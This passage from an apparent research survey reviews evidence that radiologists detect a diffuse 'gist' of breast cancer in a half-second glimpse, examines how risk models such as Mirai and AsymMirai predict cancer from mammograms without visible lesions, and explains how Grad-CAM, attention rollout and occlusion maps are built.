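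The first experiment tested whether the radiologists were noticing a difference between the left and right breast. When both breasts belonged to the same woman, d′ was 1.14. The team then paired breasts from different women, so that the normal pairs were mismatched too. d′ fell to 0.66 when a cancerous breast was shown beside one from a healthy woman, and to 0.40 when it was shown beside the unaffected breast of a different cancer patient. Symmetry therefore seems to help, but radiologists could do the task without it. It is odd that pairs from two cancer patients gave the lower score, because they should have been easier to recognise if the unaffected breasts of cancer patients look slightly abnormal. But the difference between the two scores may be noise, since it was not statistically significant and each score was based on only 20 abnormal pairs.

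The clicks were again inaccurate. When the breasts came from the same woman, 21% of clicks landed in the region around the lesion, not significantly more than the 18% expected by chance.

In the second experiment the radiologists saw one breast at a time, so they could not compare left and right. They did just as well with cancerous breasts, reaching a d′ of 1.16. They also rated the opposite breasts of women with cancer, which contained no abnormality, as more abnormal than the breasts of healthy women. The d′ for that comparison was 0.59, or about 62% correct for a reader whose miss and false-alarm rates are equal. A lucky glimpse of a lesion cannot explain this result, since these breasts had none. A radiologist asked to outline the abnormality in one of them would have nothing to draw around, even though something in the image had affected the rating.

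The third experiment tested spatial frequency, which is how finely the light and dark parts of an image alternate. One set of images kept only patterns with fewer than two light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle (a centimetre of screen in this set-up), which makes a mammogram look blurred. Another set kept only patterns with more than six, which leaves edges, strands and fine texture. The radiologists reached a d′ of 1.06 with the intact images, about 0.97 with fine detail alone and 0.26 with the blurred images, so nearly all the useful information was in the fine detail. But these mammograms did contain the cancers, and the thin spikes around a tumour are also fine detail, so this experiment cannot show that the information came from the rest of the breast.

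In the fourth experiment, radiologists viewed square patches cut from the mammograms, each covering about an eighth of a breast. Some patches were centred on a lesion, and others came from elsewhere in the same breast, from the opposite breast or from healthy women. The radiologists did best with the lesion patches, but they also distinguished lesion-free patches of women with cancer from patches of healthy women, with a d′ between 0.33 and 0.40. Their performance on these lesion-free patches did not differ significantly between the breast with cancer and the opposite breast.

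A d′ of 0.33 is small, but a breast contains several such patches. Suppose that it consists of eight, that each provides independent evidence with the same d′, and that the radiologist adds all the evidence together. The average difference between the breasts of women with and without cancer then becomes eight times as large. Random variation grows as well, but independent errors partly cancel, so its standard deviation grows only by the square root of eight. Dividing one by the other gives

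d′(whole breast) = 8 × d′(patch) / √8 = √8 × d′(patch) ≈ 2.83 × d′(patch)

This comes to 0.93 for a patch d′ of 0.33 and 1.13 for a patch d′ of 0.40. Evans and colleagues note that these values are close to those they measured for whole breasts, so weak evidence from all over the tissue could in principle account for the radiologists' performance.

However, unlike the patches in this sum, the whole breasts with a d′ above 1 contained lesions. The lesion-free opposite breast is a fairer comparison, and its d′ was only 0.59, the same as two or three independent patches would provide. Either the patches of one breast largely repeat the same information, which is plausible if the texture is similar throughout, or radiologists cannot combine the information from all the patches in half a second.

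Breast density is the most obvious alternative explanation. Women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer, and radiologists can judge density to some extent from a glimpse. In the first experiment, however, density ratings by two other radiologists correlated at only 0.02 with the abnormality ratings. This does not rule out density, because different people made the two sets of ratings, and density alone could have produced a d′ about as high as the one for the opposite breast.

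Later studies make the density explanation less likely. Brennan and colleagues calculated breast density and found no significant difference between the normal images and any of the other groups. In the 2021 experiment by Raat and colleagues, the mammograms of women who later developed cancer were less dense than the normal ones. Untrained students rated these mammograms as more normal, as one would expect if they judged by density, but radiologists rated them as more abnormal.

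### Mammograms taken years before the cancer

If the tissue of women with cancer looks different even where there is no tumour, it may have looked different before the tumour appeared. Brennan and colleagues tested this with 23 breast radiologists and breast physicians, who saw 200 single-breast images for half a second each. Forty images were normal, and there were 40 of each type listed in the table. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each type from the normal images.

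| Type of image in Brennan and colleagues | Median AUC | Lowest and highest reader |
|---|---|---|
| Breast with a current cancer | 0.81 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with signs that radiologists had overlooked | 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| Opposite breast of a woman with a current cancer | 0.64 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with no visible signs | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |

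The first and third rows nearly repeat the 2016 results with new readers and new images. Their AUCs convert to a d′ of about 1.3 for breasts with a cancer and 0.5 for opposite breasts, compared with 1.16 and 0.59 in the earlier study.

The result in the last row is new and much weaker. If a typical reader rated one mammogram from a woman who would have cancer in two years and one from a woman who would not, they would rate the first woman's as more abnormal in about 56 of 100 pairs. Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5, the level expected by chance, so the effect does not depend on one or two exceptional people. It also remained significant when the team removed the two mammograms with the highest average ratings.

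The team also checked whether readers had simply spotted the lesions. If they had, ratings should have been higher for large lesions and for lesions near the cross in the middle of the screen. Neither size nor distance from the cross significantly affected the average ratings of the two best readers, but with 40 images of each type, this test could easily miss a moderate effect.

Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, used mammograms from three years earlier instead of two. They tested 21 radiologists from the United States, nine from Britain, and 11 British radiographers who read screening mammograms but are not medical doctors. All three groups beat chance by nearly the same margin, with a d′ of 0.21 or 0.22 and an AUC of 0.53 or 0.54. Calculating the AUC in a way that allows for ratings bunched at both ends of the scale gave 0.60 to 0.62.

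A d′ of 0.21 would be of little use for screening by itself. If a clinic set a cut-off that flagged 10% of the women who would stay healthy, it would flag only about 14% of those who would develop cancer, under the usual bell-curve assumption. Evans and colleagues agree that the signal is too small for diagnosis. They propose that doctors might treat it as a risk factor, like breast density, and watch some women more closely.

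The signal was also fragile. In a further experiment, another 18 radiologists saw the early mammograms mixed with mammograms that contained visible cancers, as would happen in a clinic. Their d′ was 0.88 for the visible cancers but only 0.13 for the early mammograms, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Six of them, who worked only in breast imaging and read 6,000 to 8,000 mammograms a year, reached a d′ of 1.0 on the early mammograms. That is almost five times the value in the other groups and nearly as high as the six radiologists' d′ for visible cancers. The researchers picked out these six after seeing the results, and they recommend repeating the test with experts chosen beforehand.

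Brennan's readers did detect the signal in a mixed set, and Evans and colleagues suspect that those readers were more experienced. Across the first three groups, people who had read more mammograms in the past year performed better. The number they had read accounted for about 20% of the variation in performance, while their years in the profession made no difference.

The signal is weak, and it did not clearly grow when radiologists had more than half a second. Raat and colleagues had 16 radiologists view mammograms for 500 milliseconds, while 11 others could look for as long as they wanted but had to report their first impression, which took them about five and a half seconds on average. Both groups performed above chance on mammograms taken two to three years before a cancer. The group without a time limit had a higher d′ but not a reliably higher AUC. It also saw single breasts where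 the other group saw pairs, so a small difference between the groups would be hard to interpret.

The signal in these early mammograms also seems to lie in the fine texture, not in a visible lesion. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, removed the coarsest patterns from mammograms and found that 34 radiologists then did better on those taken two to three years before a cancer. The benefit appeared when they removed everything below 0.5 or below 1.5 cycles per degree, but a cut-off of 1 lowered performance overall. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so the benefit needs confirming. Texture does at least help explain the radiologists' impressions, since *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that software can predict them from measurements of the whole mammogram.

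All of this assumes that the early mammograms contained no visible sign of cancer. Radiologists made that judgement too, and they may have missed a faint sign in some images. This objection is weaker for images of the opposite breast, because a tumour in one breast does not usually mean there is an undetected one in the other.

### Whether a glimpse includes a location

Carrigan, Wardle and Rich challenged the idea of a global signal in *Finding cancer in mammograms* in 2018. They argued that the chance-level clicks in the Evans experiments were weak evidence that radiologists had no idea where the lesion was. A result may fail to differ significantly from chance only because the experiment was too small. A click a few millimetres outside a lesion counts as a miss, even though the radiologist clearly knew something about the location. Some correct answers of "abnormal" are lucky guesses,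 so the clicks that go with them tend to land in the wrong place.

In their own experiment, Carrigan and her colleagues tested 12 expert readers with an average of 22 years' experience. Each reader saw 160 images, each of a single breast, for either 250 milliseconds or one second. Half of the images contained one mass and half were normal. The reader pressed a key for "normal" or "mass" and then clicked on the exact location. Half of the images showed fatty breasts, in which a mass is easy to see, and the readers reached a d′ of 2.39 on these after 250 milliseconds. In dense breasts they reached 0.44. Carrigan and her colleagues regard the dense breasts as the fair comparison with the subtle cancers in the Evans experiments.

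After 250 milliseconds, the readers beat chance at locating the mass, even in dense breasts. In those breasts, they detected the mass and clicked on it 10.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% by chance. Allowing a margin of 27 mm around each mass, the radius of the largest one in the set, raised the figure to 20.4% and chance to 9.1%. After one second, the readers clicked exactly on the mass in about 24% of dense breasts and 55% of fatty ones.

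These percentages may understate how accurately the readers located the masses they reported. Twelve readers each viewed 20 images of a mass in a dense breast for 250 milliseconds, making 240 views, and 10.8% and 20.4% correspond to 26 and 49 of them. The percentages therefore appear to include masses that the readers missed altogether.

Some readers gave the right answer for the wrong reason. On the image of one dense breast, three of them clicked on the same patch of normal tissue, far from the mass. They had presumably called the image abnormal because of that patch. An analysis of the average score alone would count these as cases where a reader detected a mass without knowing where it was.

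That left the lucky guesses. To estimate how many there were, Carrigan's team borrowed a method from Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, which starts from an imaginary reader who has no global signal. This reader either sees a mass and knows where it is, or sees nothing and guesses. Let A be the number of images with a mass, Y the number of them that the reader calls "mass", and P the false-alarm rate on normal images. A normal image contains no mass to see, so every false alarm is a guess, and P is how often the reader guesses "mass" after seeing nothing. If the reader truly sees D of the masses, then A − D remain, and the reader guesses correctly on a share P of those:

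Y = D + P(A − D)

Solving for the true detections gives

D = (Y − PA) / (1 − P)

and the lucky hits are what is left over:

Y − D = P(A − Y) / (1 − P)

If a reader sees 20 images with a mass, calls 12 of them "mass" and has a false-alarm rate of 0.3, about 3.4 of the 12 correct answers are lucky guesses (0.3 × 8 / 0.7) and about 8.6 are true detections. A random click falls outside the mass and its margin 90.9% of the time. A reader who located every mass they detected and clicked at random when guessing would therefore give about 3.1 correct answers with a click in the wrong place. A real reader would need clearly more than that to show that they could detect a mass without locating it.

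The formula printed in *Finding cancer in mammograms* instead multiplies the chance of a wrong click by (Y − PA) / (1 − P), the number of true detections. In the example, this gives 7.8 rather than 3.1. It may only be a misprint. If the team used this formula in their calculations, they overestimated the number of lucky guesses and made detection without localisation look rarer than it was.

Carrigan and her colleagues found that, in dense breasts, readers detected a mass without locating it no more often than lucky guesses would predict. In fatty breasts there may have been a few more such cases than expected, but the team thought imprecise clicks and distracting normal tissue could account for them. There were only about four trials of this kind, too few for a statistical test. The team objected to the Evans experiments because failing to find an effect in a small sample does not show that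 there is none, and the same objection could be raised against this finding.

Howe and Webb used the same method to study people looking for a change between two pictures, and got the opposite answer. Participants knew that something had changed without being able to say what, more often than guessing could explain. This happened mainly when the change altered the overall statistics of the scene, the kind of information Evans and Wolfe believe radiologists use.

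The two groups of researchers also used different images. Every abnormal image in Carrigan's experiment contained a single mass with a border. The Evans images included architectural distortions, which are harder to locate, and Carrigan and her colleagues suggest that radiologists may therefore have found less to locate in them. They also accept that poor localisation cannot explain the results with opposite breasts and lesion-free patches, since these contained no mass. In their 2019 paper, Evans and colleagues call the opposite breast perhaps the clearest evidence for a global signal.

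Carrigan's results are good evidence that when a breast contains a mass, a glimpse often gives an expert a rough idea of where it is, as Kundel and Nodine proposed. The lesion-free images are good evidence that experts also pick up a global signal, which isn't tied to any location. The visible lesion provides far more information than the global signal does. Brennan's readers had a median AUC of 0.81 for breasts with a cancer and 0.64 for the opposite breasts. None of these experiments measures how much weight radiologists give to the global signal in an ordinary reading, when they have time to search.

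Park, Azer and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception*, tried to separate the two kinds of information within a single judgement. Thirteen people with experience of reading medical images and 13 with little or none viewed the same mammogram twice, first for half a second and then for two and a half seconds. After each view, they rated their confidence that the mammogram was abnormal.

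The analysis relies on the shape of the curve that plots hits against false alarms at different confidence levels. Graded evidence, which varies gradually in strength, produces a smooth curve, while an all-or-nothing discovery, such as spotting a tumour, produces a straight line. Park and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two. The experienced group had stronger graded evidence than the other group (0.47 against 0.32, on the d′ scale). The longer view did not reliably increase the graded evidence, but it did increase the all-or-nothing part in the experienced group only. The team concluded that the global impression is complete within half a second and that a search for local signs then adds to it.

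That conclusion treats graded evidence as global evidence, but the two may differ. A faint mass in one spot could also leave a radiologist with anything from a slight suspicion to near certainty. The mathematics distinguishes two patterns of confidence, but it can't be used to tell which part of the image produced either one.

### Learning to see the gist

Untrained people perform at chance on these tasks, so radiologists must learn the skill. They might learn it from explanations of what disease looks like, or from seeing many mammograms and finding out which women had cancer. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, tested the second possibility with 15 people who had no medical training. The participants rated 720 mammograms in each of nine sessions and learned after each mammogram whether they had been right.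 Nobody told them what to look for or showed them where the lesions were. Some of the mammograms showed the breast opposite one with cancer, and others were taken one to six years before a cancer appeared.

Across all 15 people, d′ rose from 0.27 before the training to 0.38 after it, but the change was not statistically significant. The team then looked separately at the nine people whose scores had tended to rise during the training sessions. Their d′ had risen by 0.21 on the final test, a significant improvement that did not appear to be confined to images with visible lesions. Selecting people whose scores rose could itself produce an apparent gain. To check this, the team simulated participants who answered at random and selected among them in the same way, and those selected gained almost nothing. Even so, the result comes from nine people, and most of their improvement had disappeared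 when they retook the test seven to ten days later.

The quick loss fits the finding that radiologists' performance depends on how many mammograms they have read in the past year. It also suggests that the participants had not learned a simple rule, such as "white patches are bad", which they could have remembered for a week. Experts with this kind of skill may be unable to explain what made an image look wrong.

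Researchers have also found quick recognition of abnormality in chest X-rays, prostate images, microscope images of cervical cells and three-dimensional mammograms, according to Raat and colleagues (2021). In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people without medical training learned to recognise abnormal tissue slides from a half-second view. They seemed to use several separate signals, some related to how quickly they had learned what normal tissue looks like.

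When radiologists do well at first glance on images that contain an abnormality, they may have picked up a global signal or noticed the abnormality itself. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by showing the opposite breast, a patch without a lesion, or an image taken before the disease was visible. Those tests all used mammograms, and it is still unknown whether chest X-rays or prostate scans contain a similar global signal.

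## Models that predict cancer from mammograms with no visible lesion

Models can also detect signs of future cancer in mammograms that radiologists consider normal. They use the image to estimate how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer in the next few years. Much of the research concerns Mirai, a model that anyone can download.

### How a risk model learns without annotated regions

In *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021) trained the risk model Mirai on 210,819 screening examinations from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. They counted an examination as positive if a pathologist confirmed breast cancer within the next five years. This label applies to the whole examination, so it does not show where the cancer appeared.

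Mirai needs the four standard mammogram views, two of each breast. A convolutional network converts each view into a list of numbers, and a transformer combines the four lists into one. From the combined list, Mirai estimates risk factors such as age and family history, unless the hospital supplies them. It then estimates the woman's risk of cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. During training, software compares these estimates with what happened to each woman and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The network can learn to use any pattern that improves the estimates, whether a speck in one corner or the texture of both breasts.

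Radiologists had read 70% of the positive training examinations as negative or benign. Some of these probably contained a cancer that they had missed, and in others the cancer may not yet have existed. When Mirai correctly predicts a cancer several years ahead, there is usually no finding for a radiologist to outline, so there is no annotated region to compare with an attention map. A radiologist could later outline the site where the cancer appeared, but that region wouldn't show what in the old image raised the score.

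For cancers diagnosed within a year, the radiologists' original assessments had an AUC of 0.92 and Mirai had 0.84. For cancers diagnosed within five years, the radiologists' AUC fell to 0.62, while Mirai's fell only to 0.76. The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, who were looking for cancers already present. But Mirai's five-year AUC also reflects cancers diagnosed later. When Yala and colleagues excluded cancers diagnosed within six months, Mirai rated 41.5% of the examinations that preceded a cancer as high risk, compared with about 14% of the others.

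A pattern spread over the whole image can also come from the equipment. Yala and colleagues trained one version of Mirai without any safeguard against this, and a second program could use its risk estimates to identify the type of mammography machine, with an AUC of 0.76. Adding a training step that penalised clues about the machine reduced the AUC to 0.50, which is chance level.

### Two large studies of Mirai's scores

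British researchers applied Mirai to screening mammograms on which radiologists had found no cancer. The mammograms came from 134,217 women aged 50 to 70 in a programme that screens every three years. Of these women, 524 were diagnosed with interval cancer before their next screening. The Radiological Society of North America reported the results in a 2025 release, *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer*.

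| Women with the highest scores | Interval cancers among them | Share of all 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19 | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 76 | 14.5% |
| Top 10% | 137 | 26.1% |
| Top 20% | 222 | 42.4% |

Random scores would have put about 20% of the cancers in the top 20%, so Mirai did roughly twice as well as chance at that cutoff. About one in 120 women in the top 20% developed an interval cancer, compared with one in 360 of the rest. The scores predicted cancers found within a year of the mammogram better than those found later, as one would expect if some of the cancers were already present.

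The other study followed Mirai's scores over time, using 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 American women, 817 of whom developed cancer. According to RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores over Time* (2026), the median score of the women who developed cancer rose from 2.1 five to six years before their last mammogram to 6.6 at the last one. In cancer-free women, the median stayed between 1.8 and 2.2. Constance Lehman, who led the study and runs a company with its own risk model, said the findings show signals "invisible to the human eye".

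That description fits the early mammograms better than the last one. The last mammogram came within a year before diagnosis, and screening detected 83% of the cancers, so radiologists could find the cancer in most of the women whose median score was 6.6. At the start of the period, when a cancer was much less likely to be visible, the median was within the range for cancer-free women. The release reports a detectable increase up to six years before diagnosis, but scores rose far more steeply in the last two years. One woman's score rose from 2.0 in 2015 to 3.6 in 2021, then to 15.3 in 2022, when a new mass was visible.

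### Lasting risk or an early cancer

In an editorial on the study, Ritse Mann and Xin Wang suggested that part of the apparent risk signal may come from unnoticed early cancers (quoted in Proffitt, 2026, *Comparing Women’s Risk Scores Longitudinally Could Significantly Change Breast Cancer Screening*). This matters for checking a model's map because an early cancer has a location, even if no radiologist could have drawn it at the time. A lasting risk, such as a tissue texture that makes cancer more likely, would probably affect both breasts and change little from year to year.

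In *Decoupling Inherent Risk and Early Cancer Signs*, Liu, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two by training the same kind of network on different images from Swedish women. An "inherent risk" model learned from mammograms taken more than a year before diagnosis and from images of the opposite breast. A "cancer signs" model learned from images of the affected breast taken in the last year before diagnosis. A third model, like Mirai, learned from all the types of images. The table gives the models' AUCs on new examinations, by time to diagnosis.

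| Model in Liu and colleagues | 1 to 12 months | More than 1 year | More than 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Cancer signs | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Trained on everything | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Breast density alone | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The inherent risk model performed almost equally well however long before diagnosis the mammogram was taken, as expected if it detects a lasting signal. Its Grad-CAM maps were broad and centred on the middle of the breast, while those of the cancer signs model were concentrated on tumour-like patterns. The model trained on all the data behaved like the cancer signs model on mammograms taken shortly before diagnosis, and like a mixture of the two models on earlier ones. Mirai may well be a mixture of the two as well.

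Liu and colleagues used a date to decide which images had no visible cancer, so some of those images may have shown signs of it. Martiniussen and colleagues examined mammograms taken two years before diagnosis and found a feature at the site of the later cancer in 32 of 61 cases, though they had picked these cases for their high AI scores.

Santeramo, Damiani and colleagues (2024), in *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better*, argue that Mirai works by finding early signs of cancer. They matched 1,693 women whose cancers were detected by screening in England with 1,693 women without cancer. They ran Mirai and three cancer detectors on two mammograms from each woman, one from the time of diagnosis (or the equivalent date for women without cancer) and one from three years earlier. Mirai was best both at detecting the cancers (AUC 0.89) and at predicting them three years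 ahead (0.67). The weakest detector scored 0.81 and 0.59. All four models also predicted large cancers better than small ones, and large cancers are more likely to have been present three years earlier.

The results for small cancers are harder to interpret. For cancers under 10 mm at diagnosis, Mirai's AUC on mammograms taken three years earlier was 0.64, while the detectors were close to chance at 0.54 to 0.56. Santeramo and colleagues note that Mirai also detected small cancers better than the others at diagnosis, so it may be sensitive to fainter early signs. But many cancers that small may not have existed three years earlier, and a lasting risk would explain Mirai's advantage equally well. The team did not check which parts of the image produced the high scores, and they accept that a change throughout the breast could explain their findings.

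*Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* (Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues, 2024) reports separate scores for each breast from a commercial detector, run on three successive mammograms from each of 116,495 Norwegian women. Four years before screening found a cancer, the breast that would develop it had a mean score of 19.2 out of 100. The opposite breast averaged 9.5, and the breasts of women who stayed healthy averaged 7.1. When the cancer was found, the affected breast averaged 82.7 and the opposite breast 5.0, slightly below the healthy average of 6.4. Nearly all of the detector's signal was therefore in the breast that developed cancer. Four years ahead, only a minority of these women showed the signal, since half of the breasts that would develop cancer scored below 3.7.

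In a study by Martiniussen and colleagues, two radiologists reviewed mammograms on which two detectors had marked the site of a later cancer four years ahead. Even knowing where the cancer would appear, the radiologists saw nothing there in 13 of the 26 mammograms marked by one detector and 15 of the 27 marked by the other. A random mark would seldom land on the right spot, so the detectors were probably responding to a real feature at that site that the radiologists could not see.

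Such cases may be fairly uncommon. RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) describes a Swedish study that tested three commercial detectors at a threshold that flags 10% of cancer-free women. Six years before diagnosis, the best detector flagged 19.7% of the women who would develop cancer. About half of these flagged women would have been flagged even if their mammograms had looked no different from those of cancer-free women. Fredrik Strand, one of the researchers, therefore overstates the result when he says that about 20% of cancers have signs already visible to AI.

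### Comparing the left and right breasts

Detectors are built to find lesions, so their signals are unsurprisingly local, but Mirai was not trained to find lesions. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) found a clue to how it works when they ran it on datasets that showed only one breast. They used a mirror image as the missing breast, and Mirai rated every woman as low risk. The scores were also low when they took complete examinations and replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other, even when the images showed a lesion that needed follow-up.

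A mirrored pair keeps the density and texture of the original breast, along with any lesion in it. It loses only the difference between left and right. Mirai's high scores therefore seem to require such a difference, and a texture shared by both breasts would not be enough. But no real woman has perfectly symmetrical breasts, and networks can produce odd results on images unlike their training images. The test also can't show whether the difference Mirai uses is in one place or spread over the breast.

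Donnelly and colleagues built AsymMirai, a simpler model that can use only local differences between the left and right breasts. It keeps Mirai's convolutional network but drops the transformer. For each type of view, it lines up the two breasts, measures how much the network's output differs at each place, and finds the window, one twenty-fifth of the view, with the largest difference. The risk score is the average of the largest differences in the two views. Because the score is calculated from these windows, their positions show which areas produced it, without a separate attribution method.

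AsymMirai's AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 within five, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai on the same women. A single local difference in each view is thus enough to achieve most of Mirai's predictive power. But Mirai may get its own scores differently. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so they share only about half of their variation. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain Mirai's score when the two models disagree.

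AsymMirai also highlights a window whatever the reason for the difference between the left and right breasts. In one woman who did not develop cancer, the window was misplaced because one view did not include her breast implant. In another, the technician had positioned the breast badly.

If the window marks an early cancer, it should stay in the same place from one examination to the next. AsymMirai predicted cancer much better in women whose window barely moved, with a three-year AUC of 0.92, but only five of these women developed cancer, so the figure is uncertain. In four of the five, the window was on or next to the place where the cancer later appeared. Most of the other women in the group stayed healthy and had breasts that changed little. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) describes a newer risk model that builds on this idea by giving extra weight to a difference that persists in one place.

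These results suggest that much of the signal is local, especially in the last years before diagnosis. Liu's inherent risk model is the best evidence that some of it is also diffuse. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* describes another risk model that gave rising scores to both breasts of a woman who later developed cancer in the left one. Over about four years, the left breast's score rose from 0.27 to 0.95 and the right's from 0.18 to 0.90. These scores would have been little help in deciding which breast to examine. This is a single illustrated case and may not be typical.

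### Measuring the texture behind a first impression

Radiologists' sensitivity to lesion-free tissue also suggests that the signal is diffuse, and software can reproduce part of their first impression. In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, 13 readers who had done especially well in an earlier experiment rated 4,191 single-breast mammograms after viewing each for half a second. The researchers averaged the ratings for each mammogram and kept the mammograms in the top and bottom quarters. They calculated 130 features of each breast, such as how widely the brightness of its pixels varies and how often pixels of different brightness lie near each other. Each feature is one number for the whole breast and contains no information about location.

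A classifier using these numbers separated the mammograms that had looked most abnormal to readers from those that had looked most normal with an AUC of 0.79. Leaving out the middle half of the images made the task easier. The AUC was 0.83 on mammograms taken two years before a cancer, with no visible sign of it. It was lowest, at 0.69, on mammograms that contained a cancer, perhaps because the readers had sometimes noticed the lesion itself.

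The classifier predicted readers' judgments, not cancer. It did just as well on mammograms of healthy women (0.82), so the textures that look abnormal at a glance also occur in women without cancer. The spread and skew of brightness values were among the most useful features. If a risk model used features like these, a map of its evidence could reasonably cover the whole breast.

### Adding a half-second impression to a detector

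If the first impression contains information that a careful search misses, combining the two should improve detection. A team led by Ziba Gandomkar tested this in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*. Nineteen radiologists assessed 60 cases, 19 of them cancers, once after a half-second view and once under normal conditions. They rated each case from 0 to 100 after the brief view and on a five-grade scale after the normal reading. The average AUC was 0.77 for the brief view and 0.90 for the normal reading.

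The team compared the two ratings separately for cancers and normal cases. Both ratings tend to be higher for cancers, so pooling the cases would have produced a correlation even if the ratings were otherwise unrelated. The correlation was practically zero among the cancers (0.012) and weak but statistically significant among the normal cases (0.238). For a normal case, a first impression 50 points higher went with an ordinary reading almost one grade higher, so a misleading glimpse may contribute to false alarms.

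Gandomkar's team took the low correlations to support the view that a glimpse and a careful reading use different information. Random error could also explain much of the result. A single half-second rating is noisy and the normal readings had only five grades, both of which pull correlations towards zero.

Multiplying the two ratings raised the radiologists' AUC by about 3% on average and lowered it for only two of them. Some of this gain may not come from gist. The five-grade scale leaves many cases tied, and any informative second rating can help break the ties. A second normal reading might have raised the AUC as much.

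In another experiment, 53 radiologists rated 80 cases (20 cancers, 40 benign findings and 20 normal cases) after seeing each for half a second. The team combined these ratings with the score of a deep-learning detector first trained on small annotated patches. The AUC was 0.79 for the detector alone, 0.76 for the radiologists' average rating and 0.88 for the two combined. With only 20 cancers, the margins of error are wide, and the range for the combination (0.79 to 0.94) overlaps the range for the detector (0.63 to 0.89).

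Averaging the impressions of 53 people also removes most of the noise, but no clinic could do this. When the team added each radiologist's ratings separately, the detector improved with 34 of the 53, and the average improvement across all 53 was about 3%. The gains came mainly from radiologists who had done well on the brief views.

Even a reliable gain would not show that a diffuse signal can improve a detector, because half a second may have been long enough for some of the radiologists to see the actual cancers.

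## How a model's map is made and scored against a human one

An attribution map would be most useful if it could show whether a model relies on a lesion, on texture spread through the breast, or on a shortcut. The common ways of computing maps work best when the evidence is concentrated in one place, and they can miss evidence spread thinly over the image. The scores that compare a map with an expert's gaze or drawing have the same weakness.

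### Grad-CAM

Each layer of a convolutional network applies many small filters to the image, and each filter responds to a particular pattern. A filter's output is a feature map, a grid with high values where its pattern is strong. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to combine the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into a single heat map.

The method starts from one output, such as the score for pneumonia. For every cell of every feature map, software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. It averages these gradients over each feature map to get the map's weight:

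weight of feature map k = average over all cells of (change in score ÷ change in the cell's value)

At each cell, the software then multiplies the feature maps by their weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero:

heat(cell) = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ × featureₖ(cell))

Finally, it stretches the grid to the size of the image and smooths the steps between cells.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative totals because they wanted to show only what supported the chosen class. The map therefore omits evidence against a finding. If a model lowered its score for a collapsed lung because the lung's blood vessels reached the chest wall, as they normally do, Grad-CAM would leave that area dark.

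The grid is also coarse. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested networks whose last layer has only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers roughly 5 cm of a chest X-ray. The smoothing makes the finished map look more precise than it is. Each cell also depends on parts of the image outside it, so the evidence may lie some distance from the bright patch.

A thinly spread signal can vanish when software displays the map. Many networks average each feature map over the whole image, multiply the averages by fixed weights and add up the results. For these networks, Grad-CAM gives essentially the same map as an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), and the score is the average of the cells' contributions plus a constant. Suppose 48 of the 49 cells contribute 1 unit each and the last contributes 5. The strong cell supplies only 9% of the total, but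 software often scales the colours from the map's lowest value to its highest, which leaves 48 cells blank and one bright. A viewer would conclude that the model had relied on that one spot.

### Attention weights

A transformer typically divides an image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches. In each layer, the attention weights for each patch add up to 1. Many transformers also have a class token, an extra element that matches no part of the image and collects information for the final output. The simplest attention map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last layer.

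But by then every patch already contains information from many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a small language model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They removed each word of a sentence in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. In the first of the six layers, the attention weights ranked the words much as this test did, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was about −0.1 in the third and fourth layers and 0.29 in the last.

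Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the information back through all the layers. It first mixes each layer's table of attention weights, W, with an identity matrix, I, which stands for the information that each patch keeps from the layer before:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

It then multiplies the tables for all the layers together:

rollout = A(last layer) × … × A(second layer) × A(first layer)

Each entry in the result estimates how much of an original patch reached the class token by any route. Rollout raised the correlation in the last layer to 0.71. It helped much less in a second language model, which classified the sentiment of sentences and where the correlation with another measure of importance was 0.09 for the raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema caution that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

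*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also does not depend on which output the map is meant to explain. If a model reports both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung, rollout gives the same map for both. A flat map is also ambiguous. If a model drew equally on the texture of all 196 patches, each would get about 0.5% of the total. The map would look the same if the model gave every patch equal weight but then used only a few of them.

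### Occlusion and SHAP

Occlusion uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Software covers one part of the image with a grey square, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, then repeats this across the image. Smaller squares give a finer map, but each one removes less evidence. Qiu used a 16 × 16 grid, which takes 256 runs per image, whereas Grad-CAM needs one run forward through the network and part of one backward.

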